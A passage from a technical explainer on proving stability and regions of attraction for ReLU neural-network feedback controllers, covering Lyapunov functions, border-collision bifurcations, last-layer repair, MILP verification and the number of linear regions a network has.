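A function that falls at every step in this way is called a Lyapunov function. Hassouneh and Abed prove that if one quadratic Lyapunov function works for two laws joined continuously at a wall, the closed loop has a resting state that attracts every starting state, wherever the wall lies. In their three-dimensional example, the two matrices have spectral radii of 0.74 and 0.78, each below 1, but they still had to find a shared function numerically before they could guarantee such a resting state. No shared function exists for L and R, because it would have to fall over three steps that enlarge the state. A network with many regions needs a function that works for all of them, and finding one can take a lot of computation.

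Eigenvalues can also mislead in the other direction. In *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps*, Simpson (2016) finds pairs of laws that each expand areas, and so are unstable alone, but together bring every state to rest. Simpson's method splits each step into a change of direction and a change of length, then averages the logarithm of the length change over the directions the state visits in the long run. In the one-neuron example, that average is about 0.076, or 7.9% growth per step.

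Simpson also finds cases where the origin is unstable but trajectories from almost every starting point converge to it. Simulations from random starting points would then converge with probability 1 and would not reveal the instability.

### What a bias changes

Now give the neuron a bias, so that

u = −1.3·max(0, x₁ − c)

with c > 0. The wall moves from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = c, and the origin lies inside the region where the neuron is off. There the closed-loop matrix is still L, so V still falls by 10% per step. It remains to find a level of V that the state can't leave.

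For a fixed x₁, V is smallest at x₂ = 0.15x₁, where it equals (1 − 0.05 + 0.025)x₁² = 0.975x₁². So V(x) ≥ 0.975x₁² for every state, and if

x₁² − x₁x₂/3 + x₂²/0.9 ≤ 0.975c²

then |x₁| ≤ c. This ellipse lies entirely on the off side of the wall and touches it at (c, 0.15c). Its next state has a smaller V and is therefore in the ellipse too, which makes the ellipse forward-invariant. Every start inside it decays, and after k steps |x₁| is at most c·0.949ᵏ.

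The certified set grows in proportion to the bias in each direction, and its area grows with the square of the bias:

| c | Largest \|x₁\| | Largest \|x₂\| | Area | Largest safe push on x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.90 | 11.77 | 0.101 |

The last column follows from the decay rate. The square root of V is a measure of length, and each step multiplies it by 0.949. A push of size w on x₁ adds at most w to this length. The state therefore stays in the ellipse, even if the push changes at every step, as long as w is never more than (1 − 0.949) times 0.987c, or about 0.051c.

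The bias doesn't prevent growth from every start. Suppose c = 1 and the state starts ten times further out than before, at (−10, −7.4). The next states are (−4.4, 9) and (10.32, 3.96). The neuron is now on and produces a control input of −1.3 · 9.32 = −12.116, which gives (−11.252, −9.288). Three steps later x₁ is −12.42, and after three more it is −13.65. The growth factor per three steps rises towards 1.255, because far from the origin a boundary at x₁ = 1 has almost the same effect as one at 0.

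Many states outside the ellipse also converge, but the one-region argument does not prove that they do. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) defines the region of attraction as the set of all starts from which the state converges to rest. Raising c from 1 to 1.5 brings (−10, −7.4) into that set. The path from this start then crosses the wall many times before it enters the ellipse. The ellipse covers this start only when c is at least 11.8, so the one-region argument can be very conservative.

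### Dangerous border collisions

Mathematicians have studied this kind of instability since the early 2000s under the name "dangerous border-collision bifurcation". A border collision happens when a changing parameter moves a resting point onto a wall. In *Dangerous bifurcation at border collision*, Ganguli and Banerjee (2005) describe the dangerous kind and derive conditions for when it occurs. The resting point is stable on both sides of the collision, but its region of attraction shrinks to nothing at the collision, and the state becomes unbounded.

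The standard test system in this literature is a two-dimensional map with two linear laws and a constant µ, which sets how far the resting point is from the wall. The controller with a bias is one of these maps in disguise. Setting X = x₁ − c and Y = x₂ + 0.9c gives

X⁺ = −0.3X + Y − 1.3·max(0, X) − 2.2c, Y⁺ = −0.9X

so µ = −2.2c. Avrutin, Zhusubaliyev and colleagues (2016), in *Dangerous Bifurcations Revisited*, analyse a nearly identical case. Their matrices have traces −0.5 and −1.5, where the example has −0.3 and −1.6, and all four determinants are 0.9. With their numbers, the three-step product has an eigenvalue of about 1.32.

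Multiplying µ by a positive number scales the whole phase portrait, including the region of attraction, by that number, much as multiplying all the biases of a network scales its map of regions. The region of attraction therefore shrinks in proportion to µ as µ goes to zero, but the eigenvalues stay the same, so they can't be used to detect the shrinking.

Avrutin and colleagues also identify the edge of the region of attraction. In their example, it consists of the states that converge to an unstable cycle of three points, two on one side of the wall and one on the other. The controller with c = 1 has such a cycle, through approximately (−8.87, −8.86), (−6.20, 7.98) and (9.84, 5.58). A state exactly on the cycle repeats it forever, but the smallest push in the wrong direction makes it diverge to infinity. Avrutin and colleagues extend the definition to systems that settle into a repeating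 cycle or chaotic motion instead of coming to rest, and find the same collapse there.

Gardini, Radi and colleagues (2025) note in *On the emergence and properties of weird quasiperiodic attractors* that divergence in these maps begins at parameters where the matrix of a repeating pattern has an eigenvalue of 1. This gives a quick way to find dangerous gains. If κ replaces the gain 1.3 in the example, the trace of RL² is 0.783 + 0.81κ and its determinant is still 0.729. An eigenvalue of 1 requires a trace of 1.729, so κ is about 1.17. R stays stable up to κ = 1.6. An engineer who checked only the eigenvalues of each region's matrix would therefore approve all the gains between 1.17 and 1.6, even though some states grow forever at those gains.

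For a ReLU controller, the practical danger is a boundary between linear regions that passes through or very near the resting state. Karg and Lucia remark that a network with no biases always satisfies their first condition, a zero output at the origin. The unbiased neuron does too, but its boundary runs through the origin, so no forward-invariant set around the origin fits on one side of it. Their lemma guarantees stability only on such a set inside the equilibrium region, so it doesn't apply to the states that diverge here.

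### The whole path has to stay inside

The cart's path from (−0.8, −0.8) left a region whose law is stable. The same happens in the one-neuron loop with c = 1, where the neuron is off at the state (0, 5) but the next state, (5, 0), is far across the wall. The linear formula for the off side is therefore correct for the first step and wrong from the second step on.

The reason is that a stable linear system can swing outwards before it decays. The cart at (0.4, 0.4) moves to (0.8, −0.4), so its position doubles before it starts to halve. The definition of geometric stability that Chen and colleagues use allows for this swing:

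‖x(k)‖ ≤ αρᵏ‖x(0)‖

Here ρ is a decay rate below 1, and α is a constant above 1. For the cart, ρ = 0.5 and α = √10, about 3.16, work. The state's distance from the origin actually grows by at most a factor of √2.5, about 1.58, on the first step. A ball of radius 0.70 around the origin fits inside the triangle, so a state that starts within 0.70/1.58, or about 0.44, of the origin never leaves the triangle.

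Other methods of analysing neural controllers have the same problem. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback* by Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) bounds a network's output between two linear functions over a limited set, and proves exponential decay for paths that remain in that set. They point out that some paths may leave it before converging, so they look for a level set of a quadratic Lyapunov function that the state can't leave, like the ellipse above. Finding such a set for a trained network with many walls requires solving an optimisation program.

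### When the system itself is nonlinear

So far only the controller has had a kink and the physical system has been exactly linear, but most physical systems are nonlinear. Gravity pulls on a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, and the usual linear model replaces the sine with the angle itself. This overestimates the force by 0.7% at 0.2 radians and by 19% at 1 radian. Even if the controller is exactly linear over this whole range, the closed loop is only approximately linear.

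The decay rate determines how much model error the proof can tolerate. In the one-neuron loop, each linear step multiplies the length √V by 0.949. If the terms missing from the linear model never add more than 5% of the state's current length, the true state still shrinks at every step and the ellipse remains forward-invariant. If they add more, the proof fails, although the system may still be stable. A larger bias moves the linear region's boundary further away but doesn't change the plant's nonlinearity, which eventually limits how large the ellipse can be.

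Close enough to the resting state, the neglected terms don't stop the system from converging. Simpson proves this even for a resting state on a wall between two regions. If every nearby start converges under the two linear laws, and the neglected terms shrink faster than the distance to rest, then the true system also converges exponentially from all starts close enough to rest. The theorem doesn't say how close the start must be, which an engineer would need to know.

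Walking robots are a demanding test because each footfall changes the equations of motion. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) look at the state of a four-legged robot once per stride, for example whenever a particular foot hits the ground. The return map takes the state at one such moment to the state at the next, and a steady gait is a fixed point of this map. The gait is stable if all eigenvalues of the map's linear approximation at that point are below 1 in absolute value.

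Zhang and colleagues argue that in a small neighbourhood with one activation pattern, training the network amounts to fitting a linear gain. The number of examples needed there depends on the number of entries in the gain, not the total number of weights in the network. They use this to explain why a few seconds of demonstration were enough to train real robots to walk forwards, backwards and sideways. The walking tests support the training method, but don't measure how far a robot can stray from its gait before the linear approximation fails.

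Impacts add a further complication, because a foot striking the ground changes the robot's velocity abruptly, whereas a ReLU controller's output never jumps. Gardini and colleagues study a simple two-dimensional map with such a jump. In some of their examples, both matrices are stable and the origin attracts nearby states, but other starting states end up on an intricate set of points and move around it forever without repeating or settling. This motion is neither chaotic nor divergent, and it can't be predicted from the eigenvalues in the region that contains the origin.

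### Predictable failure

A linear closed loop can be predictable and still behave badly. Beyond the sloping wall, the cart's sum s follows s⁺ = 1.5s − 1. The runaway cart that started at rest at position 3 never leaves this region, so its position after k steps is exactly 2 + 1.5ᵏ⁻¹, which is about 2,219 after 20 steps.

The certified ellipse has a similar weakness. The neuron is off everywhere inside it, so the controller applies no input, and the state decays only because the matrix A is stable by itself. Raising the bias enlarges the set by delaying when the controller acts. The cart has no friction and no tendency to return to the origin. If all its controller's neurons were off and the output were zero, the controller would be as predictable as a controller can be, but a cart that started with velocity 0.1 would move 100 units in a thousand steps.

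## How can one prove that a controller stays in one region or ends up there?

A proof for a trained network has two parts. One must find a set of states inside the equilibrium region that the closed loop never leaves, and then show that every start of interest reaches it. For a linear system with limits on its state and input, Karg and Lucia turn this into a procedure:

1. Run the network once at the resting state, note the activation pattern, and write down the inequalities of the equilibrium region.
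2. Compute the law u = Fx + g on that region. Check that g is zero and that A + BF has a spectral radius below 1.
3. Compute the largest forward-invariant set on which the state stays in the region and the linear law respects the limits.
4. Show with an MILP that every start lies in that set after k steps.

Most trained networks fail at step 2 because training does not make g exactly zero. The procedure therefore includes a repair that changes only the output layer.

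### The region at rest

Karg and Lucia's printed formula for step 1 (their equation 17) has two errors. A neuron with pre-activation w·x + b is on where w·x + b ≥ 0, or equivalently −w·x ≤ b, but they print −w·x ≤ −b. For neuron p of the cart controller, the printed version would require x₁ ≥ 1 instead of x₁ ≥ −1, so the origin would fall outside its own region.

Omitting the inactive neurons is more dangerous, because the result looks plausible. For example, the neuron in the one-neuron controller u = −1.3·max(0, x₁ − 1) is off at the origin. If only active neurons contribute inequalities, there are none, and the equilibrium region appears to be the whole plane. The offset is zero and the spectral radius is 0.949, so steps 2 and 3 would certify every starting state. Yet the state diverges when it starts at (−10, −7.4). Adding the inequality w·x + b ≤ 0 for each inactive neuron restores the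 missing boundary.

A network without biases always passes the offset check, but none of its regions surrounds the origin. The cart controller has no biases, so its pre-activations at the origin are all zero, which Karg and Lucia count as on. The gain for the "all on" pattern is (0.5, 1.5) and the spectral radius is 0.5, so the network passes both checks in step 2. But the pattern requires x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which only the origin satisfies, so the equilibrium region is a single point. Step 4 would then have to show that the cart comes to a complete stop after k steps, but from the positive quadrant it actually runs away.

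### Repairing the last layer

On the equilibrium region, the outputs of the last hidden layer are an affine function of the state, h = Hx + d. The rows of H and d that belong to inactive neurons are zero. If the output layer computes u = Wh + b, the repair looks for new values W′ and b′ that satisfy

W′H = −K

W′d + b′ = 0

where K is the LQR gain. Among all solutions it takes the one closest to the trained values. This is a convex problem with linear constraints, so a solver finds the best answer without any retraining.

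The second equation always has a solution, because b′ is free. The first has a solution only if every row of K is a combination of the rows of H, which Karg and Lucia write as a rank condition. For a system with n states, n active neurons with linearly independent rows are enough. The one-neuron controller fails the condition, because its only neuron is off at rest and no output weight can give it a nonzero gain there. Karg and Lucia also require the number of output weights to be at least the rank, which always holds because the matrix has one column per output weight.

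For the cart controller, H has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and every entry of d is 1. Suppose we want the gain (1, 2), which brings the cart to rest in two steps. The smallest change that gives this gain replaces the output weights (0.5, −0.5, 1) with (1/3, −2/3, 4/3) and leaves the output bias at −1. The network then computes −x₁ − 2x₂ in the triangle.

The triangle stays where it was, because its edges depend only on the weights and biases of the hidden layers. The affine function on each region also depends on the output layer, so the repair changes the control law outside the equilibrium region.

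In this example the change happens to help. Across the sloping wall, the growth factor falls from 1.5 to 1.33, and the cart that ran away from position 3 now stops after six steps. A repair to the gentler gain (0.25, 1) would have raised the factor to 1.59. Both gains are stable inside the triangle, so step 2 can't distinguish the two outcomes. The reachability check in step 4 therefore has to use the repaired network.

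### An oscillator with ten neurons

The test case in the paper is a system with two states and one input, which Karg and Lucia call a double integrator sampled every 0.1 seconds. The matrices they print describe something else:

A has rows (0.5403, −0.8415) and (0.8415, 0.5403), and B = (−0.4597, 0.8415)

The entries of A are the cosine and sine of 1, so A rotates the state by one radian per step without changing its distance from the origin. This is an undamped oscillator, whereas a double integrator with the paper's sampling time would have rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1). The printed gain, K = (0.2501, 0.8290), is the LQR gain for the printed matrices and cost weights, so the calculations are consistent and only the description is wrong. The wrong description makes the case look harder than it is, because an uncontrolled double integrator drifts away, while an uncontrolled oscillator stays at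 a fixed distance from the origin.

The repair of the ten-neuron network succeeded with an optimal objective value of 5.48 × 10⁻⁴, so the trained network was already very close to the LQR gain at rest. After the repair, the closed-loop matrix A − BK has rows (0.655, −0.460) and (0.631, −0.157). Its eigenvalues are a complex pair with absolute value 0.43, so in the long run the distance to rest more than halves per step.

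Only four of the ten neurons form the walls of the equilibrium region, a quadrilateral with an area of about 3.8. Its nearest wall is 0.46 from the origin. A state can leave the region even though the law is stable. For example, (0.95, −1.2) lies inside and satisfies the input limit, but the next state, about (1.18, 0.79), lies outside.

The largest forward-invariant set is what remains after removing every state that eventually leads outside the region or violates the limits. The standard algorithm starts with the states that satisfy the region's inequalities and the limits, removes those whose next state falls outside the current set, and repeats until no more states need to be removed. For a linear law and a polytope, requiring the next state to satisfy f·x ≤ c gives another linear inequality on the current state, f·(A − BK)x ≤ c, so each round adds a few flat sides to the polytope.

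Here one round is enough. It adds one inequality, 0.8301x₁ − 0.5576x₂ ≤ 1.192, which holds for exactly the states that will still be on the right side of one wall a step later. The input limit cuts off another corner. Karg and Lucia print seven inequalities for the final set, but two are identical, so the set has six sides. Its area is about 3.4, or 90% of the equilibrium region's.

The input must stay between −1 and 1. To enforce this everywhere, Karg and Lucia add two small ReLU layers after the output ũ:

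u = max(0, 2 − max(0, 1 − ũ)) − 1

An output of 0.3 passes through unchanged, while 1.4 becomes 1 and −2 becomes −1. The extra layers keep the existing walls and add new ones where ũ equals 1 or −1. The new walls aren't a problem in step 3, because the set used there already excludes states where the linear law would exceed the limits.

### Showing that every start arrives

That leaves the part of the state space where the controller does switch between regions. In the example, the starting states fill a polygon whose sides lie about 2.9 to 3.5 from the origin. The goal is to prove that all of these states are in the invariant set after six steps.

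An MILP can represent a ReLU exactly. For a neuron with pre-activation a and output h, it uses a variable t that is either 0 or 1 and a large constant M:

h ≥ a, h ≥ 0, h ≤ a + Mt, h ≤ M(1 − t)

With t = 0 these inequalities force h = a, and with t = 1 they force h = 0. Copies of the whole network, one per time step, linked through x⁺ = Ax + Bu, describe every possible six-step path. The solver then runs once for each inequality of the target set and finds the largest value that the inequality's left-hand side can take at step six. If all these values are within their limits, every path ends in the set. With ten hidden neurons and two more for the input limits, six steps need 72 of the 0/1 variables. Solving time can grow quickly with the number of neurons and steps.

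The proof can be unsound if M is too small. Karg and Lucia require only that M exceed the largest output of any neuron, but it must also exceed the size of the most negative pre-activation. If a neuron's pre-activation ranges from −10 to 2 and M is 3, no value of t satisfies the inequalities when the pre-activation is below −3. The solver then ignores those states and could miss a path that violates the claim. Interval bounds on each neuron's pre-activation give a safe value for M.

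For the repaired network, the solver confirmed that every trajectory from the starting polygon is in the invariant set after six steps. A separate one-step check showed that the polygon is forward-invariant, so no trajectory breaks the state limits on the way. Together, these results prove convergence from the whole polygon, including the parts where the controller is far from the LQR law. If the first check fails for one number of steps, it may still succeed for a larger number, so a failure doesn't show that the controller is unstable.

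The survey *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) notes that MILPs can also exactly represent piecewise affine systems and the solution of an MPC problem. The same kind of check therefore works when the physical system itself is piecewise affine, and it can directly compare a network with the MPC it imitates.

### Conditions on the imitation error

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, compare the network with an MPC that is known to stabilise the system. They treat the network's error, e(x) = u_NN(x) − u_MPC(x), as a disturbance. Whether the network also stabilises the system then depends on the largest error over all permitted states and on the error's Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the error changes with the state.

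The largest error controls what happens far from rest. Let V(x) be the optimal MPC cost from state x. Under the MPC, V falls at every step to at most γV, for some γ below 1. An error of size ē can raise the next value by at most sLē, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V and s accounts for the size of B. Fabiani and Goulart require

ē < (ρ − γ)c / (sL)

Here c is the highest level of V whose states all satisfy the limits, and the engineer chooses ρ, a slower decay factor between γ and 1. Under this condition the state converges to a neighbourhood of the origin, but not necessarily to the origin itself, because a fixed error matters more as the state gets smaller.

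Near rest, where the MPC applies the LQR gain, the condition instead limits the error's Lipschitz constant. On each region of the network, the error's rate of change is the difference between the network's gain and the LQR gain, so the condition limits the largest gain mismatch over all regions that meet this neighbourhood. If the powers of the LQR closed-loop matrix shrink at least as fast as ςλᵏ, the mismatch must be below −λ ln λ / (s′ς), where s′ again accounts for B. An earlier line of the proof gives the looser bound (1 − λ)/(s′ς). With λ = 0.43, as in the oscillator, this raises the numerator from 0.36 to 0.57.

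These conditions allow the state to cross walls, as long as the laws on both sides are close enough to one stable law. They don't cover the one-neuron loop with two stable laws, because its gain mismatch, measured against the law with the neuron off, is 1.3 and the limit is at most 0.05.

Fabiani and Goulart compute both numbers exactly with MILPs. They tested six networks, with 41 to 73 neurons including the outputs, on chains of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers:

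| Case | Largest error | Limit | Gain mismatch | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| c | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All six cases pass the error condition easily, partly because choosing ρ = 0.9999 makes the limit as loose as possible. With that choice, however, the guaranteed decay is so slow that V might take almost 7,000 steps to halve. Cases c and f fail the mismatch condition, but their controllers still worked well in simulation, with an average cost only about 0.001% above the MPC's. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of how a controller will behave.

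The proof of convergence to the origin also assumes the zero-offset condition, e(0) = 0. Neither MILP checks this, and a network with a small constant error can pass both. Subtracting the network's output at the origin from its output bias fixes this. The change leaves every gain the same and at most doubles the largest error, and all six networks in the table would still be within the allowed error if theirs doubled.

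*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) tightens the analysis for networks with a remaining error. Fabiani and Goulart prove convergence to a set whose radius is proportional to the square root of the error, because they use one Lipschitz constant for V everywhere, even though V is roughly quadratic and therefore nearly flat around the origin. Li and You use a bound on the slope of V that shrinks closer to the origin, and obtain a radius proportional to the error itself. Halving the error then halves the guaranteed radius, instead of reducing it by only 29%.

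They certified a network with three hidden layers of eight neurons (177 parameters) for a true double integrator. An MILP bounded its deviation from the MPC by 9.05 × 10⁻⁴. The guaranteed set covers 1% of the area of the starting set, and its radius is about 2.6 times smaller than under the older bound. All 60 simulated trajectories entered the guaranteed set within nine steps and continued to the origin. The same paper derives a network size that is always sufficient, but for this system it is about 10¹⁵ parameters, so in practice one has to train a small network and then check it.

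For a system with 12 states and three inputs, Li and You trained networks with 77,187 parameters and measured the effect of a nonzero offset. With ordinary training, the output at the origin was about 10⁻³, and the system came to rest about 8 × 10⁻⁴ from the origin. When started 10⁻³ from the origin, two of these networks accumulated about 340 and 560 times the cost of the MPC over 1,000 steps. Scaling the network's input and output to improve accuracy near the origin reduced the remaining distance to between 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. The scaling depends on the length of the state vector, so the resulting controller is no longer piecewise affine outside a small ball around the origin.

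### Building the LQR gain in

Instead of repairing a network after training, one can choose a form that has the right gain from the start. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, propose several such designs. Leaving out the input limits, one of them is

u(x) = −Kx + N(x) − N(0) − Jx

where N is an ordinary network and J is the matrix of its slopes at the origin. Subtracting N(0) removes the offset, and subtracting Jx removes the network's own gain at rest. Whatever the weights are, the controller outputs zero at the origin and its gain there is exactly K. Training is slower because J changes with the weights, but afterwards one can store J as a fixed matrix.

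Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues use smooth activation functions, so the match with LQR is exact only at one point. With ReLUs, it would be exact throughout the equilibrium region if no wall passes through the origin, because N(x) would equal Jx + N(0) there and the last three terms would cancel. The controller would then be exactly −Kx, as after the repair by Karg and Lucia, but the rest of the network could adapt to the constraint during training. Plain clipping would have to replace their smooth function for limiting the input. Steps 3 and 4 would still be necessary, because a correct gain at the equilibrium doesn't determine how large the region is or which starting states reach it.

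The experiments show why accuracy alone isn't enough. On an unstable fluid-like equation with 64 states, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues trained each design ten times for each amount of training data and ran simulations from 100 starting points at the edge of the training domain. Only the most accurate standard networks stabilised the system. All networks with the new designs did, even when trained on little data, and at lower cost than LQR alone. On a model of a fixed-wing drone, many standard networks failed despite small test errors. One followed the optimal path closely, then suddenly became unstable and settled in the wrong state.

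Li and You suggest a similar structure for future work on ReLU networks. The controller would be the sum of a linear LQR term and a network that learns the remainder, which is zero around the origin. A clipping layer would enforce the input limits.

A simpler way to deal with an offset is to prove stability around the point where the system actually settles. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) describes the network with polynomial constraints and, if necessary, shifts the coordinates so that this point becomes the origin. This proves stability without changing the controller, but the system still settles slightly away from the intended point.

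### Invariant sets that span several regions

An equilibrium region can be too small to be useful, and for some purposes it is enough to know that the state never leaves a larger safe set. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) gives an exact test for this in continuous-time linear systems. A state can leave a polytope only through its surface, so the polytope is forward-invariant exactly when the velocity never points outwards there. On the part of a face that lies in one linear region, the velocity is an affine function of the state, so its outward component is largest at a corner of that part, and the test only has to check the corners.

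A region is not forward-invariant if the state leaves it from even one corner. For a cart in continuous time, no controller can make a box with limits on position and velocity forward-invariant, because the cart is still moving outwards at the corner where both are at their upper limits.

The test also works for safe sets with holes, such as obstacles. Jouret and colleagues need to check only the regions that touch the border, which saves much of the computation. The test doesn't prove convergence, since the state might circle inside the set forever. It also doesn't work in discrete time, where a state deep inside the set can jump out in one step without touching the border. That case requires a one-step MILP like the one for the starting polygon.

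A common way to prove convergence across many regions is to train a Lyapunov function together with the controller, then verify that the function decreases along every path. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes such a benchmark for a drone that moves in a plane. A shallow ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion to keep trigonometric functions out of the problem. A proof therefore covers the real drone only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the drone's actual motion. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses enumeration to obtain exact Lyapunov certificates for deep ReLU networks.

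Each task in the drone benchmark is a randomly chosen ring of states where the Lyapunov function V lies between two levels c₁ and c₂. When c₁ is above zero, the ring leaves out a neighbourhood of the resting state. If that neighbourhood fits inside the equilibrium region and the drone model is also affine there, the eigenvalue check and an invariant set can cover it.

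## How many regions does a network have, and what does it cost to check them all?

When the state can move from one linear region to another, a proof about the controller has to cover every region the state can visit. The computation needed therefore depends on how many regions there are, and that number grows much faster with the number of inputs than with the number of neurons.

### Counting with one hidden layer

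In a network with one hidden layer, every wall is flat. With two inputs, the question is how many pieces N lines can cut a plane into. Draw the lines one at a time, with no two parallel and no three through one point. The k-th line crosses the k − 1 earlier lines, which cut it into k pieces, and each piece splits an existing region in two. The k-th line therefore adds k regions, and N lines give

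1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

For three lines this is 7, as in the cart controller. In d dimensions, N hyperplanes in general position give

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N hyperplanes. As Hanin and Rolnick point out, this sum is roughly Nᵈ/d! when there are many more neurons than inputs, and it equals 2ᴺ when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. Parallel or coinciding walls only reduce the count.

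The next table applies the formula to 96 neurons. The last column assumes a computer that checks 1,000 regions per second.

| Inputs | Regions | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,657 | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 3.5 million | 58 minutes |
| 6 | 990 million | 11 days |
| 12 | 730 trillion | 23,000 years |

Checking every region of a network with 96 neurons is easy when the network controls a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables, but impossible when it controls a drone flying in three dimensions, which has twelve.

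### Depth and the maximum

With more layers the walls bend, and the largest possible number of regions grows much faster. On inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons can compute the tent function

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two tents side by side, with four linear pieces, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten such layers contain 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces. In a single layer, 20 neurons cut a line into at most 21.

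In the 2010s, many theorists studied the largest number of regions that a given arrangement of layers allows. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) and *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra et al., 2018) derived bounds on this maximum. It grows exponentially with depth, which seemed to explain why deep networks often work better than shallow ones.

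These results concern the best possible choice of weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked in 2019 what a typical choice gives. For random weights and biases, they proved that the average number of activation regions per unit volume, in any large enough cube of input space, is at most

(T·N)ᵈ / d!

where N is now the total number of neurons in all layers. The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' pre-activations are and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. It can still enter through T, but in wide networks with the usual starting weights and layers of equal width, the steepness depends on depth only through the ratio of depth to width, which is small. Over the whole input space, a rougher argument and their experiments suggest an average of about Nᵈ/d!, the same as for a single layer.

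Along a straight line through the input space, a new region begins each time some neuron's pre-activation passes through zero. For one neuron to create many regions, its pre-activation has to cross zero many times. If the bias is random, the pre-activation must swing widely to have a good chance of crossing zero, and large, frequent swings require steep slopes. With moderate slopes, each neuron's pre-activation crosses zero only a few times per unit length, whichever layer the neuron is in. The number of regions along a line is then proportional to N, and the number in d dimensions to Nᵈ.

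This argument does not apply to the tent network, because its slope doubles with every layer, reaching 1,024 after ten, and each layer has a bias exactly in the middle of the swing. Random weights are very unlikely to produce this arrangement, and gradient-based training does not seem to either.

The theorem allows T to grow as the weights change, so the evidence on training is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions along lines through the input space. The average stayed near 96, the number of neurons. With suitably chosen weights, the same architecture can divide a line into 32³ = 32,768 regions, because each layer can compute a zigzag with 32 segments.

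They also tried to increase the number of regions by training a network of the same size to memorise random labels for points in a plane. It started with about 4,608 regions (96²/2). The count rose as the network memorised more points, but never by more than a small constant factor. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights made little difference. None of these networks was a controller, but memorisation rewards extra regions more directly than most control tasks do.

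### One binary variable per neuron

The MILP that Karg and Lucia used for the oscillator leaves the search through the regions to a solver. Its constraints become tighter if each neuron has its own bounds in place of one large constant. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation a lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, and let h be its output. Then

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ a − L·t, h ≤ U(1 − t)

where, as before, t is 0 when the neuron is on and 1 when it is off.

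A stable neuron doesn't need t. If L is zero or more, h = a replaces all four inequalities, and if U is zero or less, h = 0 replaces them. Interval bounds are enough to find many of these neurons before the solver starts. Bounds that are too loose leave some unnecessary variables in the problem, which makes solving slower but doesn't make the proof wrong.

Take the three-neuron cart controller and all starts with position and velocity between −1 and 1. The pre-activations of p and q run from 0 to 2, so both neurons are stable, while that of r runs from −1 to 3. Only r needs a binary variable. To find how large the sum of position and velocity can be after one step, the solver has two cases to consider:

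- With r on, the next sum is 0.5s, where s is the current sum and is at most 1. The maximum is 0.5.
- With r off, the next sum is 1.5s − 1, and s can be as large as 2. The maximum is 2, which occurs at the corner (1, 1).

If position and velocity are limited to between −0.4 and 0.4, r is also stable, so no binary variable remains and one linear programme gives the answer, 0.4. One linear programme is also enough for any other set that fits inside one region. The solver has no binary variables to branch on, so the solving time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

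When binary variables remain, the solver uses a method called branch and bound. It first allows t to take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating t from the inequalities then leaves h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and

h ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L)

The last inequality keeps the output on or below the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For r it allows an output of up to 0.75 where the true output is 0. If the claim holds even with this slack, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, treats t = 0 and t = 1 as separate problems, and repeats.

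In the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the work. The six-step proof for the oscillator had 72 binary variables, which give about 5 × 10²¹ combinations, but no input can produce most of them. Six copies of the controller in sequence form one deep network with two inputs and 72 neurons, and 72 lines can cut a plane into at most 2,629 regions. If Hanin and Rolnick's typical count is a good guide here, a solver that quickly rejects the impossible combinations has only a few thousand left to check.

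### Visiting the regions one by one

One can also list the regions and solve a small problem in each. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) analyses this method for networks with one hidden layer. Its algorithm goes through all the regions that the neurons' hyperplanes create. The network is affine in each region, so one linear programme per inequality can check whether the output stays within given limits. For a linear system, the same programme can check whether the next state lies in a given polytope, which is a test for forward invariance.

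The worst-case time is proportional to Nᵈ⁺²/d! times the time for one linear programme. For a fixed number of inputs d, this is polynomial in the number of neurons N. But doubling the neurons multiplies the bound by 16 for two inputs and by 16,384 for twelve, and each linear programme also gets larger.

Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, whose output is the maximum of several minima of affine functions. Such a network can represent any continuous piecewise affine function, including any that a deep ReLU network computes. But converting a deep network into this form doesn't avoid the exponential worst case, because the lattice version may need exponentially more neurons.

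Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, handle networks of any depth by walking from region to region:

1. Pick an input, record its activation pattern, and write down the region's inequalities.
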